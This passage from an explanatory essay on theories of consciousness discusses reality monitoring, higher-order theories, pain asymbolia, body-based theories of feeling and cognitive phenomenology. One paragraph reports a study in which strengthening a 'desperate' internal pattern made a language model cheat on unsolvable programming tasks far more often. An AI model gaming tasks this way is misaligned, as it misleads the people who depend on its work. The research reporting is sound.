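If X is 1 and V is 2, P is 1, −1 or 3. Only 3, the sum, reaches the threshold of 2.5, so the person judges the stripes to be real only if the brain adds the signals. When the tilts differ, the brain has no matching signal to add, and neither signal reaches 2.5 by itself.

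The final sample had 272 people. Among those shown the tilt they were imagining, 41 per cent said the stripes were real, compared with 25 per cent of those shown the other tilt. In the first group, people who said the stripes were real also rated their imagery as more vivid than those who did not, averaging 3.1 out of 5 against 2.2. Only the hypothesis that imagery and perception add together predicts both results. In a second experiment with 339 people, no stripes appeared, and those who wrongly reported some again had more vivid imagery (2.8 against 2.3). The first experiment may understate the confusion, because the researchers left out 36 people who reported stripes with the wrong tilt. Any of them who were shown the opposite tilt to the one they were imagining had reported the imagined one.

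In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra and colleagues looked for the same process in the brain. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, people in a scanner imagined a pattern with one tilt and said whether there was a real pattern on the screen, which there was half the time. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, predicted whether they would call a pattern real, even when they had only imagined it. The anterior insula seemed to turn this graded signal into a yes or a no. The researchers still need to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to find out whether its activity causes people to judge something real.

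Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, interpret the result as higher regions monitoring a visual one, as Lau's theory requires. But recordings from single cells suggest that the visual areas may not need a monitor. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, discuss a study by Wadia and colleagues, who found that 40 per cent of the cells were shared between seeing and imagining objects. A computer could still distinguish seeing from imagining using a small number of cells in the visual area. So this difference may already exist there, and frontal areas may only read it out for a report.

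All these experiments also measure judgements. Someone might conclude that the stripes were real without having experienced them as real, as Dijkstra and Fleming accept. Evidence from hallucinations could help connect judgement with experience, but it is still limited. *Is it inside my head?*, published in March 2026, reports that 23 patients with schizophrenia were worse than 24 healthy people at recognising which words they had earlier imagined. But the study tested memory, and the patients weren't significantly more likely to think they had heard the imagined words.

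### What does the prefrontal cortex contribute?

In 2006 Lau and Richard Passingham compared two conditions in which people identified masked shapes equally well but reported seeing them more often in one. Part of the prefrontal cortex was more active in that condition. This is better evidence than an ordinary comparison of seen and unseen stimuli, because a difference in performance can't explain the extra activity. But people with prefrontal damage don't go blind. Del Cul and colleagues found in 2009 that such patients needed a somewhat longer delay before the mask to see a digit, which suggests that the region affects the threshold for experience but isn't the only source of experience.

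More recent results are mixed. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings from inside people's skulls, finds that the recordings broadly fit theories that locate experience in sensory areas beyond the primary ones. *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision* found that frontal and parietal areas represent things people don't consciously see in much the same way as things they do see. Information about a stimulus can therefore reach the front of the brain without being felt. Higher-order theorists can accept this, because representing a face isn't the same as representing oneself as seeing a face. But then they can't use prefrontal activity that represents faces as evidence for their theory.

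Ferrante and colleagues point out that their failure to find information about orientation in the prefrontal cortex is also a problem for any higher-order theory in which that region supplies the content of experience. It is less of a problem for theories in which the prefrontal cortex only has to mark a signal in the visual areas as real, since the details can stay in the visual areas.

### Learning to describe oneself

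The psychologist Axel Cleeremans thinks that a brain learns to be conscious. According to his radical plasticity thesis, neural activity is unconscious to begin with. The brain learns to predict how its actions will affect the world and how activity in one of its regions will affect another. In doing so, it redescribes its own activity to itself. In 2007 Cleeremans and two colleagues illustrated the idea with a pair of artificial networks. One learned to recognise digits, and the other took the first one's internal activity as input and learned to bet on whether the first was right.

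Cleeremans says that experiences occur only in systems that have learned that they are in certain states and have learned to care about some of those states more than others, so betting well isn't enough. He gives valuation a larger role than Rosenthal or Lau does. His theory predicts that training can change what people experience, as when a novice learns to taste differences between wines. A first-order theorist would expect this too, because practice changes the brain's sensory areas.

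In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued that the brain builds a model of the whole organism, including its body, feelings and thoughts, and places it within a model of the world. He denied that anyone has a self in the sense of an inner thing that owns their experiences. On his account, people can't recognise the model as a model because the processing that produces it is hidden from them, so they simply find themselves in the world. Metzinger calls this transparency and, unlike Harman, uses it to explain why what people represent seems real to them.

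Illusions show how easily this model can change. In 2007 Metzinger, Olaf Blanke and others had people wear goggles that showed their own back as though it were two metres in front of them. When the experimenters stroked the person's real back in time with the strokes they saw on the virtual one, people tended to feel that the virtual body was theirs. The experimenters then moved them and asked them to walk back to where they had been standing, and they went too far towards the virtual body. This is good evidence that a model determines where people feel they are, but not that they would feel nothing without one, since everyone in the experiment was conscious throughout.

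The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the model that matters is the brain's model of its own attention. He argues that the brain uses this simplified model, called the attention schema, to control attention, much as it uses a simplified model of the arm to control the arm. The schema leaves out the competing cells involved in attention and represents attention as a sort of invisible grasp that the mind has on things. In his theory, when people say that they are aware of an apple, they are reporting what the schema contains. This puts the theory close to illusionism, the view that experience isn't what it seems to be.

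The theory neatly explains how cues that GY wasn't aware of could direct his attention, since attention differs from the model of attention. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano also trained an artificial agent to catch a falling ball using a movable window of clear vision. It learned well when it had a model of where the window was and badly without one, so a model of attention is useful. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that such a model might be reflected in the frontal areas whose activity tracked how vivid their volunteers' experiences were. But Graziano's own account aims to explain why people say they have experiences, and someone who thinks that a burn really hurts will also want an explanation of the pain itself.

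### How a threat becomes a feeling of fear

LeDoux and Brown apply a higher-order theory to emotion. Many scientists believe that circuits around the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, produce both the feeling of fear and responses such as freezing or a racing heart. LeDoux and Brown think these circuits control the responses but don't produce the feeling.

1. Signals from the eyes reach the amygdala, which triggers freezing and a faster heartbeat. This can happen before the person sees the snake.
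2. The visual cortex represents the snake, and memory supplies facts about snakes. Frontal and parietal areas combine these in working memory, still unconsciously.
3. A further representation of this state makes the person conscious that there is something dangerous here.
4. Memories of who they are and what has happened to them join in, so the danger is now a danger to them.
5. They notice their pounding heart, which fits what they learned about fear as a child, and the whole experience becomes one of being afraid.

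Only the last steps amount to fear. On this view there is no unconscious fear, and Winkielman and Berridge were wrong to call the effect of their hidden faces unconscious emotion.

LeDoux and Brown give four reasons to separate the feeling of fear from the defensive responses. How afraid people say they are is only weakly related to how their bodies respond. Threatening pictures that people deny seeing can still activate the amygdala and affect the body, but these people don't report fear even when asked to examine their feelings closely. The same happens in patients with blindsight. People with a damaged amygdala can still feel afraid.

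The second and third reasons depend on people's reports, so they face the criterion problem. The fourth seems stronger, but the evidence for it is mixed. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues found that three patients without a working amygdala panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide. One of them, known as SM, had earlier shown almost no fear of live snakes or a haunted house. LeDoux and Brown predict that damage to the defensive circuits should mute fear without eliminating it. The panic fits that prediction, but SM's calm around snakes is hard to describe as merely muted fear. Perhaps the amygdala is needed to recognise threats in the outside world, but the body can detect suffocation without it.

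### A higher-order state with nothing beneath it

A higher-order representation, like any other, can presumably be wrong. Suppose someone's brain represents them as being in pain when no first-order state represents any damage. Rosenthal accepts that this would feel just like being in pain. Block objected in 2011 that Rosenthal's theory then stops making sense, because it was supposed to explain how a pain becomes conscious, and in this case there is no first-order pain to become conscious.

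Brown replies that having the right higher-order representation just is having the experience, whether or not there is a first-order state for it to represent. He therefore gives up the idea that consciousness is a relation between two states. He and LeDoux support this view with Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost much of their sight have vivid hallucinations. In a rare form, the visual cortex is badly damaged, so there seems to be too little first-order activity to account for what people see. But damaged areas may still be partly active, and in more typical cases, where the problem is in the eyes, researchers have recorded activity in the visual areas during the hallucinations.

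The reply is consistent, but if the higher-order state is enough by itself, the detailed map in the visual areas only causes experience and is not part of it. The higher-order state then has to contain all the richness of a visual scene, which makes the evidence that the prefrontal cortex carries so little detail a more serious problem. Lau's theory largely avoids this because the monitor needs a sensory signal to classify. Even so, the monitor could presumably malfunction and register a signal when there was none.

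### Infants and animals

An infant with a burnt hand probably has no thought that it is in pain. If experience requires such a thought, the burn doesn't hurt, which almost nobody believes. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports the same objection about animals, since higher-order theories might imply that many of them, or even all, have no experience. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defended one such theory, was for a time willing to accept this, but most people would sooner give up the theory.

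Rosenthal's defenders say the thought can be very simple, and an infant needs only some minimal way of representing its own state. Lau has an easier answer, because the automatic sorting in his theory needs no concepts. Any animal that reuses its senses to imagine or remember has to distinguish what is there from what isn't. Rats, for example, seem to go over paths in their heads. His theory would still exclude animals that never imagine or remember in this way, however strongly they react to injury.

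LeDoux and Brown think animals might be conscious that there is danger, but wouldn't feel fear without awareness of themselves. *The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary on emotion in animals, objects that all mammals have similar emotional circuits, and that approaching or avoiding things already involves an implicit sense of self. LeDoux and Brown would answer that we have no good evidence that these circuits produce feelings by themselves even in people, who can tell us what they feel. That gives us reason to doubt that rats feel fear, but little reason to deny it confidently. The dispute is also partly about the word "fear", since a rat that felt terrible near a cat would be suffering whatever we called the feeling.

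### Why should representing a state make it felt?

Thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious, and being aware of one's own digestion doesn't make it conscious either, so it is puzzling that being aware of an unfelt pain should make it hurt. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a 2026 review of a book by LeDoux, raises a version of this puzzle, asking why the process is anything more than further cognition if the brain is only representing its own contents again.

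Rosenthal can answer that the higher-order thought doesn't change the pain. A conscious pain is just one that a person seems to themselves to be in, and nothing can seem that way to a stone. This explains why stones are different, but it relies on the word "seem", which can be read in two ways. On one reading, things seem a certain way to a person if they represent them that way, and an unconscious thought is enough for that. On the other, how things seem is how they feel, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Higher-order theorists think the word has only one sense here. Their critics think the theory explains the difference between pains people know about and pains they don't, but not why either should hurt. The same complaint applies to workspace theory and to theories based on structure, so it isn't a reason to prefer them.

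### What the maze agent would need

The maze agent represents the maze and its own hunger, but it has nothing that represents its representations. Each theory would add something different.

| Theory | What to add to the agent |
|---|---|
| Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts | A symbol for itself, and thoughts such as "I am detecting the junction" that it doesn't reach by inference |
| Lau's reality monitoring | A process that sorts signals into real steps, replayed steps and noise |
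| Cleeremans's radical plasticity | A second network that learns to describe what the first is doing, and a preference for some of its own states over others |
| Metzinger's self-model | A single model of the agent in its world, which it can't recognise as a model |
| Graziano's attention schema | A simplified model of what it is prioritising, which it uses to control its priorities |
| LeDoux and Brown on fear | A defensive response, a record of its own past, and a representation of itself as in danger |

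Lau's addition looks the easiest. At present the agent can't confuse a replayed step with a real one, because the programmer wrote separate instructions for each. Suppose both arrived through the same channel, with a strength of about 1 for real steps, 0.4 for replayed ones and 0.1 for noise. The agent could then sort them with two comparisons, counting anything above 0.7 as real, ignoring anything below 0.2 and treating the rest as replayed. *Beyond the reducing valve* compares reality monitoring to a type of artificial network, already in wide use, that learns to tell genuine pictures from generated ones. Lau could say that such systems lack other things that experience needs, and the agent certainly lacks a smooth quality space.

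Metzinger's transparency condition is even easier to meet, because the agent can't recognise anything as a model, including its own states. His theory must therefore rely almost entirely on its other requirement, a unified model of a self in a world, to distinguish felt states from unfelt ones.

It is less clear what would count as a higher-order representation, and *Meta-representations as representations of processes* identifies this as a difficulty in building one into an artificial system. Copying the number 0.9 to another part of memory wouldn't be enough, because the copy would still be about food. A better candidate is a number that rises whenever the agent's predictions fail and, when high, makes the agent explore more. This number would be about the map rather than the maze, and it could be wrong, for example if a single faulty sensor reading made an accurate map look out of date.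 By Shea's standard, it would be a real but very crude representation of the agent's own state. A higher-order theorist who doesn't think the agent now feels uncertain has to say what a richer version would add.

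## Must the representation matter to a living body?

*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) quotes a 1928 case report in which a patient laughs during a painful test, says "oh hurts, that hurts" and stretches the hand out further towards the examiner. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel, the doctors who wrote the report, named the condition pain asymbolia. It results from brain damage, usually a stroke or a tumour, and is very rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases, though *Pain asymbolia*, a German review, suggests the condition may be more common than doctors assume.

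These patients seem to feel something without minding it. If a representation became an experience by mattering to its owner, an injury that didn't matter to someone at all shouldn't feel like anything.

### Feeling pain without minding it

In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and two colleagues described six patients with asymbolia. The researchers pinched and pricked the patients, applied painful heat and pressure, and threatened them with slaps and needles. None of the patients pulled away, winced or got angry, and some laughed, although their hearts beat faster and they sweated as normal. Three of the patients also had their pain thresholds measured, which averaged 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between the level at which they first felt pain and the level they called intolerable was over 600 per cent greater than in the healthy group.

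The patients were also indifferent to other threats. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) lists reports of patients who ignored spoken warnings, put their fingers into flames, or didn't flinch when someone came at them with a hammer or a knife. One man recognised a lorry's horn but didn't move, and the lorry almost ran him over. Patients could still have some negative emotions, and one drank when thirsty.

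The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought that asymbolia removes the unpleasant part of pain and leaves a bare sensation. As Bain points out, this doesn't explain why a patient would ignore a lorry. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that asymbolic patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, which would explain their indifference to both pain and danger.

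Bain agrees that the patients lack care for their bodies, but thinks this changes the pain itself. He defends evaluativism, which says that an unpleasant pain represents part of one's own body as damaged or in danger, and also represents that damage as bad. Representing the damage as bad makes the pain unpleasant and moves the person to act. Bain thinks this evaluation depends on care, as fear does. Someone who sees a rock falling towards a vase will be afraid for the vase only if they care about it. In his view, because the patients don't care about their bodies, their pain represents damage but doesn't represent it as bad.

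Klein's own theory of pain is a version of imperativism, the view that the content of a pain is a command. The pain of a sprained ankle, for example, has a content like "keep weight off this ankle", with higher or lower priority. Suffering is a further reaction to the command. Klein thinks that asymbolic patients still get the commands but don't treat the body as having any authority over them, like someone who hears a policeman shout "stop" and assumes he means somebody else. Bain asks why a lack of care for the body should make an unpleasant pain any less motivating. Klein can say that the patients have the pain without the suffering, but he also thinks that these commands normally motivate people by themselves, so he relies heavily on the loss of authority to explain why they don't motivate these patients.

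Martínez (2023), in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, raises a different problem for Klein. A constant stream of text messages about a stranger's stolen bicycle is distracting even to someone who doesn't care about the bicycle. Similarly, if people with asymbolia merely didn't care about their bodies, they should still find a persistent pain distracting. In his view, pain contains both information and a command, and the brain computes the command by combining information about the damage with information about the person's goals and situation. Asymbolia would interrupt this process after the first stage, leaving the information but no command. This explanation seems better than Klein's because it accounts for the loss of salience as well as the loss of value.

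But none of these theories explains why the first layer is felt. Bain's definition starts with a bodily experience and adds badness to it. The doctor who reads about a burn on a chart also represents the injury as bad, but it doesn't hurt her. Bain can answer that a person has to experience the badness, not just believe in it. This is plausible, but it relies on the difference between experience and belief, so it can't explain that difference.

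### Do the patients feel anything?

Griffith and Kind doubt that these patients are in pain. Two patients in a 1931 report said they remembered someone inflicting the pain but hadn't felt it. In a 1948 report, two others repeatedly said that a pinprick didn't hurt, even when it drew blood. Many patients also had trouble understanding language, so it is hard to know what they meant by "hurt".

In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) reply that some patients had no such trouble, and that anyone whose pain had changed so much might struggle to describe it. They think that patients who never called anything painful may instead have had a condition in which people can't feel pain at all. They also point out that morphine often has a similar effect on pain. Reports of this are much more common than reports of asymbolia, but they come from people who are heavily drugged.

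The location of the damage that causes asymbolia is also uncertain. All six of Berthier's patients had damage to the insula, a region folded inside the cortex that receives signals from the body. But according to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, nobody has replicated the finding that insula damage causes asymbolia, and its patient remained emotionally aware of pain despite severe damage to the insula on both sides.

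The dispute about the word "pain" matters less here than in theories of pain, because even Griffith and Kind accept that the patients experienced something. If that is right, a person can feel something happening to their body without it feeling bad. The valuation of an injury would then explain why it feels bad, but not why it feels like anything.

But all these patients had living bodies with needs. According to several theories, experience depends on having such a body, even if some experiences are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

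### Needs that come from the body

According to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, an emotion such as fear is a set of changes in the body, and the feeling of fear arises when the brain maps those changes. The brain maps the body to keep conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range needed for survival. Roughly, things feel bad when the body is moving out of that range and good when it is returning to it.

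On this view, the maze agent's hunger is a poor imitation because it is only a setting, (1,0), that a programmer can choose. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a learning rule that would give the agent something more like a need. Suppose the agent has stores of food and water, and each should be at 10. Its total need, D, is the sum of the two stores' distances from 10. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D.

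If the food store is at 4 and the water store at 9, D is 6 + 1 = 7. A meal that adds 5 to the food store brings it to 9 and reduces D to 2, so the meal is worth 5. A drink that adds 5 to the water store brings it to 14 and raises D to 6 + 4 = 10, so the drink is worth −3. If the levels were swapped, the drink would be worth 5 and the meal −3. The value of everything in the maze now depends on the agent's own condition, so nobody has to specify its goals.

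Damasio would still want the stores to belong to a body that could really fail. In 2019 he and Kingson Man suggested building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout, so the robots would have something to protect. A robot built this way would benefit from representing damage to itself, but that doesn't explain why the representation would be felt.

Jaak Panksepp, another neuroscientist, connected feelings more directly with action. He described seven emotional systems in the deeper parts of the mammalian brain, including ones for fear, rage, play and the care of young. Electrical stimulation of these regions can make an animal attack, flee or explore, and animals will work to switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off. Rats whose cortex is removed soon after birth still play. Panksepp concluded that the stimulation feels good or bad to the animals and that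 such feelings don't need a cortex. But the maze agent would also learn to repeat any action that raised its reward, so working for stimulation doesn't prove that an animal feels anything. LeDoux and Brown make a similar objection about defensive circuits and fear.

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, building on Panksepp's work, thinks that the most basic kind of consciousness is a felt need and that it comes from the upper brainstem. Damage to a small area there can put someone in a coma. Children born without most of their cortex can still smile, laugh and cry in ways that suit what is happening. The comas might show only that the brainstem switches on experience that is produced elsewhere. The children's behaviour is better evidence for Solms's view, although they can't say what they feel.

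Solms would object to adding the agent's needs together. A body can't make up for a lack of air by drinking more water, so it must track each need separately and deal with the most urgent one. He argues that this is why each need has its own feeling, and that people feel a need when their automatic responses can't meet it. For example, breathing is usually automatic, but someone in a smoke-filled room feels an overwhelming need for air and has to decide which way to go. They can tell from the feeling whether a choice is making things better or worse.

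We could give the agent separate needs, a way of choosing between them, and a measure of its confidence in each plan. Solms accepts that an artificial system could have feelings if it worked in the right way. But the agent could tell its hunger from its thirst using only labels, so Solms needs to explain why a brain would have to feel the difference.

### Predicting the body and having a point of view

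The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that emotions and the sense of being a self are predictions about the body's condition. The brain cannot observe the heart or the stomach directly, so it must infer their condition from signals, which it also tries to predict. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can change the prediction, as it usually does when a shadow turns out to be a cat, or change the body so that the prediction comes true.

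Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and the signals indicate 36. The brain keeps its prediction and makes the person shiver or look for a coat. It could instead remove the error by changing the prediction to 36, but if it kept doing this as the body cooled, the person would freeze. The brain can also make someone want a coat before they go out. In Seth's view, experiences of emotion and mood reflect how well this control is going, so they don't have shapes and edges the way experiences of objects do.

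This idea may help explain asymbolia. *Pain suffering and the self* links the condition to how the brain regulates the body, and describes patients as sensing bodily damage that doesn't seem to matter to them. We would expect an injury to feel roughly like this if the brain could no longer relate it to the organism's survival.

The agent could predict the levels of its stores and act to keep the predictions true, but Seth would not conclude that it had feelings. He suspects that experience depends on being alive, because in animals the control extends down to cells that continually renew themselves. Prediction alone can't explain why temperature control is felt, since a thermostat with a good weather forecast could also turn on the heating early.

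Axel Cleeremans and the neuroscientist Catherine Tallon-Baudry proposed in 2022 that experience is valuable in itself to whoever has it. People do many things for the experience, such as climbing a mountain for the view. Experience also gives people a single scale for comparing options, so someone choosing between a good meal and a concert can ask which they would enjoy more. This partly conflicts with Solms's view that needs are too different to measure on one scale. The agent already has such a scale, since it can compare a meal worth 5 with a drink worth −3. But its numbers don't reflect any enjoyment, and Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry think enjoyment gives things their value to a subject.

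They still have to say what makes something a subject. Tallon-Baudry suggests that the brain gets a first-person point of view partly by monitoring the heart and stomach, which constantly send it signals. In 2014 she and her colleagues found that people were more likely to report a faint image if their brains had responded more strongly to their heartbeats just before it appeared. This supports a link between bodily signals and perception. But the volunteers were conscious whether or not they noticed the image, so the study doesn't show that monitoring the heart makes someone a subject.

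### A grey wall and a racing heart

Theories based on value have trouble explaining neutral experiences. A grey wall can look grey to someone who doesn't find it good, bad or interesting. A defender can reply that people always have some slight interest in what they look at. A more convincing reply is that only a creature with needs can have experiences, but not everything it experiences has to matter to it. Solms takes roughly this view when he says that the cortex can produce conscious sight only when the brainstem arouses it. But this view doesn't explain why the wall looks grey, since a beige wall may matter just as little to someone and still look different.

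Much of the body's regulation also goes on without any feeling. People don't feel their kidneys adjusting the salt in their blood or their pupils shrinking in bright light. Ukachoke (2026), in *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, describes what happens when hot water spills on someone's foot. Nerves make the skin redden, the spinal cord pulls the foot back, and the heart speeds up, all before the person feels any pain, though the pain may affect the later stages of these responses. These processes help keep the person alive, so in one sense they matter a great deal, but that isn't enough to make them felt.

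Damasio can answer that the brain hasn't yet mapped the changes in the body, and Solms can answer that the automatic responses are coping. Asymbolia is a harder case for Damasio, because the patients' hearts raced and they still didn't mind the pain. He could say that their damaged brains no longer mapped these changes properly. Damasio and his colleagues have reported that people can still have feelings after severe damage to both insulas, an obvious place for such a map, so he gives the brainstem a larger role.

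### Why should metabolism count?

A language model has no body to regulate, but it can have internal states that affect its behaviour somewhat as emotions would. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories to find a pattern for each emotion, then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns while it worked. On seven programming tasks with no honest solution, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they weakened the "desperate" pattern and about 70 per cent when they strengthened it, sometimes without any sign of desperation in what it wrote. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), moving a model's internal states towards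 joy or anger changed the emotional tone of its output. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their results don't imply subjective experience. They note that the model has no body, that it uses the same patterns for its users' emotions and those of fictional characters, and that they found no lasting emotional state in its activity. The patterns are good evidence that the model has emotion concepts that do much more than a definition, but not that it feels emotions.

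The philosopher Evan Thompson's enactive view gives a reason to think that nothing matters to such a model. On this view, meaning begins with self-maintenance. A bacterium must keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in, or it falls apart. The sugar it swims towards is food because the bacterium needs it to keep going, not because of the sugar's chemistry alone. This makes value depend on what an organism needs now, so a hot pan would be bad for Swampman from his first moment. Millikan's account instead makes content depend on what helped an organism's ancestors.

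The agent doesn't maintain itself, even with its two stores. Its program runs just as well when the stores are at 0 as at 10. Even if the program deleted itself when either store reached 0, it still wouldn't make or repair any of its own parts. A robot that had to find fuel and replace its worn components would come closer to what Thompson has in mind.

Self-maintenance might not be enough for experience. Thompson wrote in 2007 that a bacterium probably has no first-person awareness, because that seems to require a nervous system, though he has since argued that we should take seriously the idea that all living things are sentient. So the enactive view may explain how something can be good or bad for an organism without explaining why it would feel good or bad.

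People who think experience requires life often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. A simulated calculator does add, however, so the comparison with a storm supports their view only if we already have reason to think that experience, like rain, can't be produced by simulating it.

A better test is to compare cells within the human body. Liver cells take in nutrients and repair themselves, apparently without feeling anything. So do the spinal cord cells that make a foot pull away from hot water. The brain cells involved in pain have a metabolism too, so if they differ from the others in producing feeling, the reason must be something else, such as how they are connected or what they do together. An enactivist can reply that metabolism is necessary but not sufficient. They would then need to explain why a system that had everything except metabolism would feel nothing.

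## Is meaning itself produced by experience?

Some philosophers think a mental state is about something because of how it feels. They think the theories so far get the order wrong by starting with a representation and then trying to explain what would make it felt. On their view, the doctor's concept of a burn differs from a dictionary entry because she consciously grasps what a burn is, and the concept's links to memory and action are secondary.

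Intentionality is the usual word for being about something, and phenomenal intentionality is intentionality that comes from experience. The idea that experience can produce intentionality is easiest to accept for the senses, because it is hard to imagine someone having an experience just like seeing a red cube without representing a red cube. The doctor's thought is a harder case. She feels no pain in her own hand when she reads the chart, so if her thought is about burns because of how it feels, thinking must have some other kind of feel.

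### Does thinking have a feel of its own?

Galen Strawson asked readers to compare two people listening to the same French news broadcast, one who speaks only French and one who speaks only English. The same sounds reach both, but their experiences differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Strawson thought sensory experience couldn't fully explain the difference, so understanding must add an experience of its own, which philosophers call cognitive phenomenology.

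Michael Tye, Jesse Prinz and others reply that imagery, inner speech and emotion account for the difference. The French speaker might picture the flooded town in the report, repeat a phrase silently and feel sorry for the people there. The broadcast may also sound different to her, because she hears separate words where the other listener hears a continuous stream. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology*, philosophers tend to agree that a bird expert and a novice can have different perceptual experiences of the same bird under the same conditions. Knowing French can presumably change how the broadcast sounds in a similar way.

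Other examples try to keep the sounds and images the same. Terence Horgan and John Tienson used the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words are the same, but the images may differ. Angela Mendelovici suggested a case in which the images should match too. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, and both look like circles. Suppose one person looks at a megagon and thinks "that's a megagon", while another, who has the two words mixed up, looks at a chiliagon and thinks the same words. If their thoughts feel different, neither images nor inner speech can explain the difference. But nobody can have both people's experiences and compare them, so the case only illustrates what good evidence would look like.

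Alvin Goldman pointed out that people with a word on the tip of their tongue are aware of what they want to say, although they can't remember how the word sounds. Eric Lormand answered that they experience only a gap, much as one can hear silence, together with a feeling of effort. This seems incomplete, because someone searching for "sextant" and someone searching for "abacus" would both experience these things, yet each would immediately reject the other's word. Unfelt knowledge could explain the rejection, though, so the example doesn't prove that the meaning itself is felt.

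People also disagree about what they find when they examine their own thoughts. Charles Siewert describes a friend asking whether he has brought the book. For a moment he doesn't know which book she means, and then he realises, without needing words or pictures. Robert Wilson tried a similar exercise with the thought that George Bush was president. The first time, he had images and sounds from a speech on CNN. After a short break he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like. Someone who thinks meaning comes from experience can say that different experiences may produce the same meaning. That would explain a thought that feels different on two occasions, but not one with no relevant feel at all.

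### Knowing what one is thinking

In *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, Pitt (2004) tries to settle this disagreement with an argument about self-knowledge. People normally know what they are consciously thinking without working it out. Pitt divides this knowledge into three abilities and argues that each requires thought to have a certain kind of feel.

- People can tell a thought from other conscious states, such as a pain or an image, so thinking must feel different from all of them.
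- They can tell one thought from another, so different thoughts must feel different.
- They can identify which thought they are having, so the feel of a thought must make up its content.

Inner speech can't be what gives a thought its meaning, because someone can say a sentence in their head without understanding it. Pitt (2011) argues more generally, in *Introspection, Phenomenality and the Availability of Intentional Content*, that the familiar kinds of sensory experience are neither necessary nor sufficient for conscious thought.

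Joseph Levine offers another explanation of the three abilities. When someone thinks about burns, their brain may also represent, without any inference, that they are thinking about burns. Pitt answers that this couldn't give people the knowledge they have unless the thought already had a feel. But Block's imaginary blindsight patient has immediate knowledge of an X without any visual experience of it. If he is conceivable, people could conceivably know their own thoughts in the same way.

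Pitt also argues, more briefly, that since all conscious states have a feel and some thoughts are conscious, some thoughts have a feel. In The Brains Blog's *Thought and Cognitive Phenomenology* (2017), Michelle Montague similarly says that we must either accept cognitive phenomenology or deny that there is conscious thought. Block's distinction allows a third option, that a thought is conscious because its content is available for reasoning and speech. Pitt says he never uses "conscious" in that sense, but his critics can use it that way.

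### From feeling to meaning

The phenomenal intentionality programme has weak, moderate and strong versions. The weak version is that some mental states are about things because of how they feel. The moderate version adds that all other states with content get it at least partly from felt ones. The strong version is that every state with content has it because of how it feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most supporters accept the moderate version, but Pitt and Mendelovici defend the strong one.

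Horgan and Tienson argued for the programme in 2002 by imagining two creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their lives. Because things look the same to both, their perceptions must share much of their content. They also have the same feeling of accepting what they see, so they have the same beliefs about it. Their other thoughts feel the same too, so many of their beliefs about things they can't see will also match.

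One of the creatures might be a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the same stimulation as a normal brain. When the other creature is lying on a beach, the brain in the vat seems to believe, falsely, that it is too. Swampman would also mean something from his first moment, provided he had experiences.

Even if feel and content always go together, this doesn't show which depends on which. Tye could accept that the two creatures share both, and say that they feel the same because they represent the same things. Supporters of the programme therefore need a reason to think that only experience could supply the content. They often point to cases in which everything else seems insufficient to determine it.

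In an example from Saul Kripke, a child has never added a number as large as 57. Everything the child has done with the word "plus" fits addition, but it also fits an operation called "quus", which gives the same answers for numbers below 57 and gives 5 if either number is 57 or more. So 20 quus 30 is 50, but 60 quus 30 is 5. Asking the child to add 60 and 30 wouldn't settle which operation the child means, because children make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add. Similarly, whatever causes someone to think "rabbit" is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts, so the cause doesn't settle which of the two they mean. Supporters of the view that experience produces meaning say that people mean addition and rabbits because thinking about these feels different from thinking about quus and rabbit parts.

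This requires thoughts to have a very precise feel, which Tye and Prinz deny. It is also hard to see how any feel the child has now could settle the answers to sums nobody has considered. And if all the physical facts leave meaning open but experience settles it, experience must be something beyond the physical facts, which physicalists will not accept.

Someone who thinks meaning comes from experience can also hold that experience consists in a functional role or in the right links to the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The five links might then produce meaning by producing experience. Woodward would reject this because he thinks causal relations alone can't make one thing be about another.

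But it isn't obvious how a feeling could do it either. Kenneally (2018), in *Intentionality from Structure*, compares the simplest parts of experience to paints. A dab of red isn't about anything, but enough paint, arranged in the right way, can depict a battle. Kenneally thinks that experiences come to be about things in a similar way, without having to be related to them. This would help explain how people can think about Bigfoot, since nobody can be related to something that doesn't exist. But the same painting could fit many battles equally well, so something else has to settle which battle, if any, it depicts.

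### Beliefs during sleep and unseen barriers

When the doctor is asleep, she still believes that burns need cooling. She isn't thinking about burns, so nothing she feels at the time could give the belief its content.

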